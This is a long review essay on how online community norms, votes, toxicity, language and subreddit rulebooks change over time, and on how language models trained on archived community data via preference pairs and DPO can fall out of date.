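# How Online Community Norms Change and Whether Models Aligned on Archived Behavior Fall Behind

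## Norms, acceptance signals and the ways a model can become outdated

A community norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what is acceptable to say or do in an online group, such as a subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit). Researchers have begun to train language models to follow the norms of particular communities. The easiest training material to obtain is a community's archive, the stored record of its past posts, votes and moderator decisions. The archive is always older than the conversations the model later joins. If members have since come to judge things differently, the model's alignment is stale, meaning that it follows norms the community used to hold.

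Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) raised this worry before today's chatbots existed, in *Like trainer, like bot?*, a study of software that flags offensive comments. They pointed out that even a system trained only on a site's own comments can reproduce historical patterns that no longer fit the site. Such a system restricts new comments according to what other people found offensive in the past. They argued this point but did not measure it, since their experiment compared groups of raters rather than periods of time.

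### What members do, what they approve of and what the rules say

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents an account in which a norm rests on two expectations, that other people will behave in a certain way and that they think one ought to. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but this habit is not a norm because they would do it whatever others did. Private opinions are not enough to establish a norm either, because people can misjudge what others think. In one study that the entry describes, every landlord interviewed would have rented to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Such misjudgments can sustain a norm after most people have stopped believing in it.

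Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people think one should do. *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions* (2019) gives the example of recycling. "Everybody should recycle" is an injunctive norm, and the observation that many people don't is a descriptive one. Online communities also have written rules, which are norms that moderators have published, for example in a subreddit's sidebar.

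The subreddit r/ChangeMyView shows how much norms and acceptance signals can differ. People post an opinion they hold and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Its volunteer moderators publish five rules for comments. Rule 1 requires a direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. Rules 2 and 3 forbid hostility and accusations of bad faith. Rule 4 governs the "delta", a Δ symbol that people award, with an explanation, to a comment that changed their view. Rule 5 requires substance, so moderators remove comments that consist only of a link, a joke or an expression of agreement.

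*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), which studied r/ChangeMyView, treats written rules as injunctive norms. That holds fairly well for the rules as worded but much less well for the rules as applied. In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) surveyed 798 users and compared their answers with the moderators' private records. Users' support for Rule 1 averaged 4.5 on a five-point scale, level with Rule 4 and above the other rules. But when users read comments reported under Rule 1, they predicted that moderators would remove 39% of them, and moderators had removed 80%. The correlation between users' own opinions on removal and the moderators' decisions was only .15 for Rule 1, the lowest of the five rules, and .45 for Rule 4, the highest. So people can strongly support a rule and still disagree with most of the moderators'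 decisions under it. Agreement is probably better on ordinary comments, because a reported comment is one that its author thought acceptable and at least one other person did not.

*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to name qualities that might explain why 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits drew so many upvotes. Humor was among these qualities in at least three quarters of the subreddits. A one-line joke on r/ChangeMyView could therefore be common and well liked but still break Rule 5.

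Many norms are never written on a rules page. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) found 42 written rules across five subreddits for people recovering from opioid addiction, but still had to use community signals and earlier studies to identify the expectations that no rule mentioned.

### Traces of approval and their gaps

A model learns a community's expectations indirectly, by training on acceptance signals, which are traces of approval or tolerance such as upvotes, replies, or a comment being left up. The choice of signals depends on the platform. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) used upvotes and comment depth on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, replies and continued threads on specialist forums, and likes and reposts on the Russian network VKontakte. They describe acceptance as evidence of what a community does in practice and warn against reading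 it as endorsement.

Of the acceptance signals, votes come closest to a direct judgment of a comment, but they also depend on when it was posted. Earlier comments get more exposure, so they tend to score higher. Reddit also displays scores, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so later voters don't judge independently of earlier ones.

Replies are harder to interpret. On r/ChangeMyView, Rule 1 requires direct replies to a post to disagree with it or question it, so a large number of replies doesn't show that readers approved of the post. A delta is much more explicit, but it usually records only the original poster's judgment of whether an argument worked. Rule 4 forbids using deltas as a stronger kind of upvote.

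Persistence is another possible signal of acceptance, but a comment may stay up because members approve of it or because nobody reported it. Removal is more deliberate, but it is a moderator's decision, and r/ChangeMyView had 19 moderators when Koshy and colleagues studied it. Removed comments also tend to be missing from the data. Goyal and colleagues dropped them, along with comments that users had deleted themselves, partly because there was no text left to analyze. A model trained on such an archive gets few examples of what the community would not accept. Moderation logs could fill this gap, but they are private. Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, and only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything the study required.

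All of these signals miss the people who only read. Voting or commenting on r/ChangeMyView requires a Reddit account, as *I understand your perspective* (2026) notes, so readers without one are not counted. Even the survey of 798 users went only to people who had commented. Gerard and Volkova add that the signal also excludes departed members. But an old archive can also give departed members too much weight, because the votes of people who left years ago still count in the totals.

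### From votes to a trained model

Researchers usually train on votes by turning them into preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023) contains about 385,000 such pairs from 18 subreddits, including 41,646 from r/ChangeMyView. The prompt is a post, and the responses are two comments made directly on it. The dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score, and marks that comment as preferred. It leaves out pairs in which the earlier comment is ahead, because that lead might only reflect greater exposure.

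Both comments in every pair must have a score that shows at least one upvote, so the lower-ranked comment is less popular rather than rejected. On r/ChangeMyView, where Rule 1 applies to exactly these comments, a typical pair ranks one objection against another. A model trained on these pairs learns which objections readers preferred, but very little about what moderators would have removed. The collectors also started from each subreddit's thousand top-scoring posts of all time, so the data mixes pairs from years apart.

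A second way to use an archive relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so they can be treated as neighboring points in space. Software can then measure a new reply's acceptance density, which is how closely it resembles replies that members accepted in similar contexts. Gerard and Volkova's method, density-guided response optimization, uses this measure to build its preference pairs.

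Either way, the pairs can go into direct preference optimization, or DPO. Earlier practice trained a separate reward model to score responses and then applied reinforcement learning. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the language model on the pairs without either step. Training minimizes this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

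$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

*x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred response and *y_l* the other response. *D* is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to response *y*. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The positive number β sets how strongly the model is held near that copy. The function σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)) converts the margin *m* into a number between 0 and 1.

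Before training, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities, so *m* is 0, σ(*m*) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the margin rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the other down, most strongly for pairs with a low or negative margin.

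The formula doesn't take dates into account. *D* is a fixed collection in which a pair from 2014 counts as much as a pair from last week. Suppose members of a forum used to prefer a sarcastic reply to a plain one but now all prefer the plain one, and the archive holds 100 judgments on this pair, 70 from before the change and 30 from after. The loss is then lowest where σ(*m*) = 0.7, so training shifts the model toward the sarcastic reply from where it started, even though all current members prefer the plain one.

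### Three changes that look alike in the data

People in a community seldom agree completely, even on a single day. Koshy and colleagues showed each comment to two users, and the two disagreed on 30% of comments about whether to remove it. One reversed verdict is therefore no evidence that a norm has moved. It may be noise, and a judgment is better written as a probability:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{content}, \text{context}, \text{time})$$

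The bar means "given". Content is the text itself, context is the setting in which it appears, and time is when people judge it. Context is a separate term because the same content may be acceptable in one setting and not in another. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* mentions that moderators may allow jokes on most days but forbid them during a serious event. If they delete a joke on the day of a disaster and leave a similar one up a month later, the norm may not have changed.

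Call this probability the acceptance function. The share of all comments that a community accepts in a given period depends on the function and also on what people happen to write:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid t) = \sum_{c,\,x} P(c, x \mid t)\; P(\text{accept} \mid c, x, t)$$

In this formula *c* is content, *x* is now context and *t* is time. The first factor is how common each combination of content and context is, and the second is the acceptance function.

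Topic drift is a change in what people write about, and it can occur while the norms stay fixed. Suppose a debate forum's members accept 60% of comments about taxes and 40% of comments about dating. If 80% of the comments are about taxes and the rest are about dating, the overall acceptance rate is 56%. If the share about taxes later falls to 20%, the overall rate falls to 44%, even though members judge comments on each topic as they did before. Someone who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the forum had become stricter.

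Norm drift is a change over time in how a community judges the same content in the same context. In an invented forum with a fixed membership, for example, 60% of members accept a sarcastic reply to a post about taxes one year, but only 30% of the same membership accepts the same reply to the same sort of post three years later.

The acceptance function can also change because different people are judging. Suppose veterans accept a sarcastic reply 30% of the time and newcomers 70%. The reply's chance of acceptance is 34% when veterans cast 90% of the votes and 62% when they cast 20%, even if nobody changes their mind. If the newcomers have stayed and become the community, its norm has drifted through replacement of its members. If they were visitors who followed a link to one popular post, the members' expectations haven't changed, and a model retrained on those votes would learn the preferences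 of people who have left.

The group of people judging can change greatly. r/ChangeMyView opened in January 2013. *Winning Arguments* (2016) reported over 211,000 subscribers, and *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reported over 3 million users by March 2023. The effect of such a change depends on how differently the groups judge, and the difference can be very small. Binns and colleagues found that women's toxicity scores for the same Wikipedia comments were on average only 0.043 lower than men's, so a different balance of men and women among those raters would hardly have changed the averages. Veterans and newcomers to a forum with unusual rules may differ much more.

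One remaining question is how fast the acceptance function changes. General theory allows for almost any speed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites norms that collapsed abruptly, such as the tolerance of smoking in public without asking, but also corruption, which persists despite doing enormous harm to society. Written rules are the easiest part to track over time because communities publish them. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024) collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits to measure how common rules about AI were and how the rules changed.

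To measure how much accuracy a model loses by training on an older version of the acceptance function, researchers can compare it with a model trained on recent judgments and test both on the same new comments. A fall in accuracy on newer comments does not by itself show this loss, because those comments may cover unfamiliar topics or be harder to judge. Standard test sets often cannot support the comparison. The Stanford dataset, for instance, splits posts into training and test sets by post ID rather than date, so a model can score well on it and still be years behind current norms. The dataset does record the time of every comment, so researchers could run a time-split test by training a model on an earlier period and testing it on a later one.

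## Long-term studies of how communities write and what tone they reward

Online communities leave behind far more text than moderation records, so the longest studies of how they change use text. Researchers compare what members wrote in different periods over several years. Most of this work concerns descriptive norms, meaning how members write, and only a few studies also look at how other members received that writing.

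### Reviewers who stopped adapting

In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues studied two communities of people who review beer. For every month they built a snapshot language model, a small statistical model of how members wrote at that time. It assigns a probability to each bigram, or pair of adjacent words. The distance between one review and the community's current language is the review's cross-entropy:

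$$H(d, M_t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 P(b_i \mid M_t)$$

Here *d* is the review, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ are its bigrams, and *M_t* is the snapshot model for month *t*. A high cross-entropy means the wording was unusual for that month. If the model gives every bigram in a review a probability of 1/8, the cross-entropy is 3 bits. If other members then drop those phrases, a later month's model might give the same bigrams a probability of 1/32. An identical review would then score 5 bits, so a reviewer's distance from the community can grow even if their writing doesn't change.

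The study found that members first aligned their language with the community's and at some point stopped adapting, according to *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, places that point about a third of the way through a member's stay, whether the stay lasted one year or ten.

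A language model trained once on an archive is much like a reviewer after the turning point. The comparison is limited because the study measured wording, not whether readers minded the old wording. But both communities kept to one subject, so topic drift is a weaker explanation here than it would be on a general forum.

The neat life cycle may partly reflect how the researchers divided up the data. *A Latent Space Analysis of Editor Lifecycles in Wikipedia* (2014) criticizes the practice of cutting each member's lifetime into fixed slices. A member's total stay is also known only after they leave. People who are losing interest may stop picking up new expressions and then leave, in which case the conservative phase is more a sign that they are about to leave than a result of how long they have been members.

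The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) repeated the test with "bursty" words, which suddenly become popular, and followed each author in stages of five documents. In many communities, authors used more of these words early on and fewer at the end, much as the beer reviewers did. But in Reddit's gaming community, they used them most at the beginning and steadily less after that.

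### People who move between communities

Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, applied a similar measure to people who post in many communities. They collected all 76.6 million posts submitted to Reddit up to early 2014 and selected 157,000 people with at least 50 posts each. These people posted in about five subreddits in their first ten posts and tried 2.5 new ones in every ten after that. Tan and Lee compared each post with all posts in the same subreddit that month, using single words instead of bigrams.

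The researchers found no ageing. When they looked only at parts of speech or at the 100 most frequent words, such as "the" and "of", the distance between a person's language and the community's leveled off. When they used the 1,000 most frequent words, which include many content words, people's language kept moving closer to the community's over their first 50 posts.

The two results can be reconciled because the studies treat users who fall out of step differently. A beer reviewer who falls out of step with the community is still counted that way in the data. A Reddit user who tires of one subreddit can start posting in another, and Tan and Lee then compare that person with the new subreddit. Someone could therefore fall out of step with every community they join and still look adaptable overall, provided they leave each one soon enough.

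The studies also cover different parts of users' posting histories. Tan and Lee's main language results cover each user's first 50 posts, but their users averaged 152. For the heaviest posters, the first 50 may not extend far beyond the beer reviewers' learning phase.

Some of the convergence could come from how it was calculated. Tan and Lee built each month's model from all the posts in a subreddit, including the one they were testing. They also found that people drift toward smaller subreddits, where a single post makes up more of the model's data and so looks more typical.

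Even so, there is good evidence from elsewhere that people adjust to the community they are in. In *From toxicity to conformity*, Alvisi, Popa and colleagues (2026) analyzed over 500 million Telegram messages sent between 2015 and 2024. They selected people who had sent at least 100 messages in each of two or more group chats, and used software to label messages as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away. For each person, they fitted a line relating the person's share of toxic messages in each chat to that chat's share.

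Most people were ruder in rude chats and more polite in polite ones. The pattern held in all six datasets and across four languages. Comparing the same person in different chats partly rules out the explanation that rude people simply choose rude chats. Alvisi and colleagues state that this is evidence about behavior, and that message records alone cannot show what a group approves of.

The beer study is the closer analogy for a model trained on one community's archive, because the model stays the same while the community changes. Unlike a person, the model can't move to other communities.

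### New words without new norms

Language can change quickly in a community whose standards are not changing at all. Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, measured how fast vocabulary turned over in 283 subreddits during 2013 and 2014. They defined the volatility of a word *w* in month *t* as

$$V_t(w) = \log\frac{P_t(w)}{P_T(w)}$$

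where *P_t(w)* is the word's frequency in that month and *P_T(w)* its frequency over the subreddit's whole history. If "easter" is four times as common in April as over the whole period, its volatility in April is log 4, or about 1.4. Averaging over the words in all comments gives a score for the subreddit.

The researchers counted only nouns, which mostly reflect what people are talking about. A subreddit for fans of the Seahawks, an American football team, ranked among the most changeable because games and players came and went. r/thewalkingdead, about a television series that was still on the air, was also near the top, while r/startrek fell below the median. These rankings don't measure how quickly each community's views of acceptable behavior change. What a model learned about acceptable behavior from an old archive of the football subreddit might still be current, even though its information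 about players would be badly out of date.

Researchers can study norms more closely by comparing a community's language with that of a chosen group of its users. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) trained two snapshot language models for each month on Gab, a social network with few restrictions on speech, one on users whose posts scored high for hate and the other on users whose posts scored low. It then tested both models on all of that month's posts and found that the community's language came to resemble that of the high-hate users over time.

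This change is more informative than a new set of football players, but it has at least two possible causes. Ordinary users may have adopted hateful language, or hateful users may have written a growing share of the posts. Because the test data included the models' training posts, the second cause could produce the result even if nobody on Gab changed how they wrote.

### What readers reward

Votes measure community acceptance more directly than word counts do, but raw vote totals are a poor guide to change. In *Evolution of Reddit*, Singer, Flöck and colleagues (2014) examined nearly 60 million submissions from 2008 to 2012. The average score (upvotes minus downvotes) rose over the period, and they suggest that Reddit's users had become less critical.

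But Reddit was growing exponentially. If 60% of voters like a post, it scores 20 with 100 votes and 200 with 1,000, so the average score can rise without any change in users' attitudes. The posts also changed. Links to the image host Imgur rose from zero in mid-2008 to 26.6% of submissions at the end of 2012, and the number of subreddits receiving posts in a month rose from 213 to 32,202.

In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a comment's tone from everything else that affects its score. They started from the return potential model, which the social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in the 1960s. The model plots a behavior along one axis, for instance from very rude to very polite, and the group's approval of each degree along the other. The curve peaks at the behavior the group likes best.

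An archive contains only what people wrote, whereas a survey can ask them how they would react to each degree of politeness. To supply the missing alternatives, Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite each comment in five versions that kept the content but varied along one dimension, such as from "very toxic" to "very supportive". Automatic filters removed a third of the rewrites.

Separate models then rated the original and each rewrite on the dimension. Another set, trained separately on each subreddit's votes, predicted each version's vote score from its text, the title of the post above it and the time. In Park and colleagues' example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality score from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted vote score from 2 to 5, so they attribute the three extra votes to formality.

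The method gave sensible curves when applied to comments from 13 subreddits between 2019 and 2023. r/askscience, whose rules forbid jokes, preferred serious and supportive comments. Its parody, r/shittyaskscience, had a weaker preference for supportive ones. Given two real comments, the best version of the vote predictor picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for averages over thousands of comments but fairly weak for any single comment.

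Jackson also described two properties of a norm that are relevant to how it changes. Intensity is how strongly the group approves or disapproves of a behavior, and crystallization is how much its members agree. If everyone in one group would rate a sarcastic comment 5 out of 10, while half of another group would rate it 10 and the other half 0, both groups have the same average rating. Only the first group has a crystallized norm, because its members agree.

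Park and colleagues tested whether these properties, measured up to 2021, predicted how much intensity changed afterwards. Strong norms with little agreement behind them changed the most, as Jackson had expected, but the relationship was modest. Intensity alone explained 27% of the variation for humor, 17% for politeness and 4% for supportiveness. Adding crystallization raised the figure to 23% for politeness and 10% for supportiveness but made little difference for the other dimensions. Part of the effect may also come from scale, since the same percentage change is larger in absolute terms for a norm that starts out stronger.

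The 2020 US presidential election is the study's clearest case of change over time. The study averaged norm intensity over half-year periods. In both r/republican and r/democrats, the preference for humor and for supportive comments rose steeply in the second half of 2020 and then declined continuously until 2023. In r/libertarian, the preference for supportive comments rose over the years, with little sign of an election effect. If these curves are right, a model trained on votes from the election period in either party's subreddit would have overrated jokes and encouragement for about the next two years.

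It is less certain whether this was norm drift. Rewriting a comment holds its content fixed within a half-year, but the comments from late 2020 were on different subjects from those of 2022. People may always have liked encouragement under posts about an election and had more such posts to read. Park and colleagues' predictor takes the time of posting as an input, so one could give it the same comments with different dates and see whether the curve still moved. This test would be reliable only if the predictor had learned the effect of dates correctly.

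They also studied a split among amateur investors in 2021, when members who disliked the culture of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. Over time, the new subreddit grew more supportive and less humorous, while the original grew less supportive and more humorous. Both changes could have happened because people moved to the subreddit that suited them, without anyone's preferences changing.

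### Three decades of rude comments

The strongest evidence for stability is research on toxicity. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) collected about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. They scored each comment with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, and counted those scoring above 0.6. The table gives the range across the topics they sampled on each platform.

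| Platform | Years | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |

Discussion on Usenet, a network of forums that predates the web, was about as toxic as discussion on Twitter decades later. Voat and Gab, which moderated very little, stand out more than any time period does. Almost everywhere, longer conversations contained a larger share of toxic comments, fewer people took part as a conversation went on, and toxicity stayed level from the start of a thread to its end. Comments above the toxicity threshold did not attract more likes as they grew more toxic.

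These findings count against the idea that online manners have collapsed, but they are much weaker evidence that any given community's norms stayed the same. Avalle and colleagues compared patterns between datasets and did not publish a year-by-year record of toxicity for any single community. Only Usenet covers the 1990s, and its data stop in 2005. Comments on Facebook news pages, from 2009 to 2016, make up about three quarters of the collection.

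A deeper problem with using this work to study norms is that the people who labeled comments for Perspective mostly worked on recent texts and applied present-day standards. Avalle and colleagues acknowledge that readers in the 1990s might not have minded some of the Usenet comments that Perspective marks as toxic. This was acceptable for their purpose because they wanted a single standard throughout, but that standard fixes the time in the acceptance function at the present. If Usenet readers in 1995 laughed at a joke that readers in 2005 found offensive, Perspective would give it the same score in both years.

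They did check for the opposite error, in which the tool misses insults that have gone out of use. They randomly relabeled some non-toxic comments as toxic and recalculated the link between thread length and toxicity 500 times for each error rate. Only one of the four Usenet datasets was sensitive to small error rates. But real errors are unlikely to be random, because old slang clusters in particular groups and arguments.

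The choice of tool can also determine whether a study finds a trend. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets and found that incivility rose over time. The rise was stronger for severe incivility (about 5% of tweets) than for incivility of any degree (about 22%). The researchers did not find the same trend with Perspective, which they attributed to its known limitations over time and across languages. Politicians are not an online community in the sense used here, but the disagreement is a reason for caution when Perspective shows no change over time.

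Other recent work is similarly mixed. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found that between 0.62% and 1.08% of conversations on GitHub, a platform for software collaboration, were toxic each month from January 2024 to January 2025. The highest rates were near the end of that period. An earlier study reported that toxicity declined between 2012 and 2018. Thirteen months of data are too few to show that the decline has reversed, but they give no sign that it continued.

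Style has changed more consistently than rudeness. *Patterns of linguistic simplification on social media platforms over time*, the published version of *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024), reports that English comments over the same 34 years became shorter, less varied in vocabulary and less repetitive almost everywhere. A model imitating an old archive might therefore sound long-winded even in a community that is no less tolerant of long comments than before.

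### Changes that averages hide

A platform's average tone can shift when its users change topics. *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025) found that climate posts mentioning COVID-19 were more likely to be toxic on both Twitter and Reddit, except among posts that linked to climate science.

The arrival of new people can also move a community's average in the opposite direction from its existing members. In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) analyzed 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014. The average comment grew shorter over the years. But among users who first posted in the same year, those who stayed wrote longer comments over time, after an abrupt initial drop. This was true for every starting year.

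Both can be true. Suppose 100 members each write one 200-character comment in the first year. In the second year, they each write one of 220 characters, and 300 newcomers each write one of 120. The average comment length falls from 200 to 145 characters, although every original member now writes more. Newcomers can shift average votes and toxicity in the same way.

Following individual communities reveals changes that don't show up in a platform's average. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* tracked two communities that moved to Voat after Reddit banned them. The share of toxic comments rose from 21% to 30% in GreatAwakening and from 29% to 36% in the other. These levels depend heavily on the measure. Avalle and colleagues, using a different classifier with its own definition of toxicity, report 10% for GreatAwakening on Voat.

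The increase within each community is more informative than its level, because the researchers used the same classifier before and after the move. Still, the increase could mean either that members became more tolerant of abuse or that they already tolerated it on Reddit, where the platform's rules held it back.

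## What archived rule pages show about the pace of change

Written rules are easier to date than other evidence of a norm. A rules page has definite wording on a given day, whereas the score on an old comment combines votes cast over time. In 2010, the front page of r/sports displayed only one rule, a request that people not downvote opinions they disagreed with. By 2024, r/politics displayed a long list of rules sorted into categories.

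Reddit provides only a subreddit's current rules, so researchers recover older ones from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Archive saves pages at irregular intervals. If a rule is missing from a copy saved in March but appears in one saved in September, moderators added it sometime in those six months. *Rule Taxonomy and Timelines*, a public dataset of subreddit rules from April 2018 to June 2024, therefore gives the dates of the copies on either side of each change.

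Future studies may have fewer archived Reddit pages to work with. According to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, people have been unable to save Reddit pages to the Internet Archive on demand since August 2025 because AI companies were scraping the copies.

### Twelve years of rulebooks

For *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg collected 10,183 copies of rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, saved between January 2011 and July 2023. They split the text into individual rules and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort them into 12 categories, such as harassment, spam, off-topic posts and enforcement (for example, a rule that leaves bans to the moderators' discretion).

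The researchers then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats every rulebook as belonging to one of a few hidden types and estimates how likely each type is to contain each category of rule. Seven types, which they call governance regimes, fitted the data best. Each percentage in the table is the estimated chance that a rulebook of that type contains that category of rule.

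| Regime | Typical rules |
|---|---|
| Minimalist | Few rules of any kind |
| Basic Civility | Harassment (88%), little else |
| Content Curation | Formatting (100%), staying on topic (94%) |
| Safety & Non-Commercial | Harassment and advertising (100% each), staying on topic (90%) |
| Broad Regulation | Wide coverage, including voting (56%), politics (51%) and hate speech (48%) |
| Strict Regulation | Enforcement and spam (97% each), formatting (93%) |
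| Other | Rules peculiar to the community, often humorous |

Newer subreddits tended to start with more rules. In each yearly group of subreddits whose first archived rulebook dates from 2011 to 2013, 37% to 51% were Minimalist. From 2016 onward, new subreddits increasingly began with Basic Civility or Content Curation. Existing subreddits also tended to add rules. Of their month-to-month regime changes, 1,160 were toward heavier regulation and 796 toward lighter. Van Koevering and colleagues compare this to a ratchet, in which rules expand easily but rarely contract, and call the trend irreversible.

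The figures support a weaker claim, that rulebooks have tended to grow but moderators often shorten them too. The 796 moves toward lighter regulation are 41% of the total. Large changes to a subreddit's rulebook increased the number of rules in 52% of cases, left it the same in 7.6%, and reduced it in about 40%. In 2018, when Reddit redesigned its site, large changes removed 1.3 rules on average. A model trained on an old archive could therefore allow what a community now forbids or avoid what it now permits.

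To find out what leads a subreddit to adopt a rule, the researchers paired subreddits month by month and estimated the chance that one would adopt a rule the other already had. Subreddits with more active users were more likely to adopt rules in each of the 12 categories and to move into each of the seven regimes. Similar topics and shared moderators each predicted adoption in some categories, but shared users never raised the chance significantly. Part of the effect of size may come from the archive, since people probably save the pages of large subreddits more often, which makes new rules there easier to spot.

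Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, found a similar link with size using current rules instead of archived pages. In August 2024, they downloaded 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers on Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers. A server with ten times as many users had 34% more rules on average, and its rules contained 53% more words. Because the study compares different servers on one date, it can't show that any particular server adds rules as it grows. But together with the Reddit study, it suggests that old rulebooks become outdated soonest in fast-growing communities.

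### Why rarely revised rules still score 0.70

Van Koevering and colleagues also measured how often moderators changed each category of rule. Their measure, volatility, has nothing to do with the volatility of words that Zhang and colleagues calculated. For rules in category *k*, it is

$$V_k = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{t} \left|\,n_k(s,t) - n_k(s,t-1)\,\right|}{\sum_{s}\sum_{t} n_k(s,t)}$$

where *n_k*(*s*, *t*) is the number of rules in that category that subreddit *s* had in month *t*. The top of the fraction adds up all changes in this number. The bottom, called exposure, adds up the rules themselves, counting each one again in every monthly copy where it appears.

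Enforcement rules had the highest score, 1.08, based on 2,710 changes over an exposure of 2,499. Off-topic rules had the lowest, 0.70, based on 9,361 changes over an exposure of 13,394. The researchers conclude that communities broadly agree on basic conduct and seldom revise rules about it, but struggle with how to enforce them.

A score of 0.70 is hard to reconcile with rules that moderators rarely revise. If a subreddit has three off-topic rules in nine monthly copies and a fourth in the tenth, that is one change over an exposure of 31, or 0.03. Across all 12 categories, the study counted 43,085 changes over an exposure of 54,789, or about four changes for every five rules seen. Taken literally, that rate would mean most of a rulebook changes between one copy and the next.

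Gaps between copies probably explain part of this. The study had about 4.5 copies per subreddit, and the formula divides by the total number of rules across those copies, regardless of the time between them. A subreddit that starts with four rules and adds one a year for three years would score 3/22, or 0.14, with yearly copies, but 3/187, or 0.016, with monthly copies. Long gaps can also hide changes, since a rule that moderators add and then repeal between two copies appears in neither.

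The first copy of each rulebook may inflate the score further. In a separate count of large changes, the researchers treated a rulebook's first appearance in the archive as its creation. If they did the same when calculating volatility, a rulebook with 4.5 copies would score 0.22 even if it never changed.

Labeling errors are another possible cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same category as the majority of three human coders for 67% of the rules in a test sample. The coders disagreed with one another about as much, so many rules probably fit more than one category. If moderators reword a rule and its label switches from off-topic to formatting, the formula counts two changes, one in each category, even though the norm is the same. A new layout can also register as a change, because the software split rules at line breaks, numbers and periods.

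Errors like these affect rare categories most. An extra 250 false changes would raise the enforcement score by 0.10 but the off-topic score by less than 0.02. But about 960 of the 2,710 enforcement changes would have to be false to explain the whole difference between the two scores. The ranking is therefore more believable than the scores, which are a poor estimate of how many rules change in a year.

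The study's count of 4,717 large changes should be read with similar care. The study used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all rules in two versions that appear in only one of them. It compared rules by category, not exact wording, and counted a change as large if the distance was at least 0.5.

Of these changes, 2,691 were replacements, 504 were purges that removed every rule and 1,522 were creations. A creation is the first archived copy of a rulebook, which moderators may have written long before. A change can count as a replacement even if no rule was removed. If a subreddit keeps its two rules and adds three of other kinds, the distance is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6, which is enough to count. About a third of all pairs of successive copies contained a replacement, but the copies in a pair could be far apart in time.

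### Rates from other records

Fang, Yang and Zhu (2023), in *Shaping Online Dialogue*, had much denser records, with a median of 59 copies per subreddit. They followed 967 popular subreddits for 17 months, from April 2018 to August 2019 (Van Koevering and colleagues describe the study as covering three years). The researchers detected no rule changes in 480 of the subreddits and 948 changes in the other 487. The average across all 967 was about 0.7 changes per subreddit per year.

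This rate is a more useful estimate of pace than the volatility scores, but it has errors in both directions. Fang and colleagues counted the rules in three broad groups and looked for changes in those counts, so they missed most rewording. They also dropped changes that fell in long gaps between copies. But their software put about a quarter of the rules in the wrong group, which could create false changes, and the period included Reddit's 2018 redesign. Additions outnumbered removals by about 2.5 to 1.

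A single average also hides differences between young and old communities. In *Studying rule trajectories in reddit communities*, Reddy (2023) grouped subreddits by the year they opened. In every group, at least half of the first rules appeared in less than a year, and these were most commonly rules about civility. Subreddits kept adding bans on particular kinds of content later.

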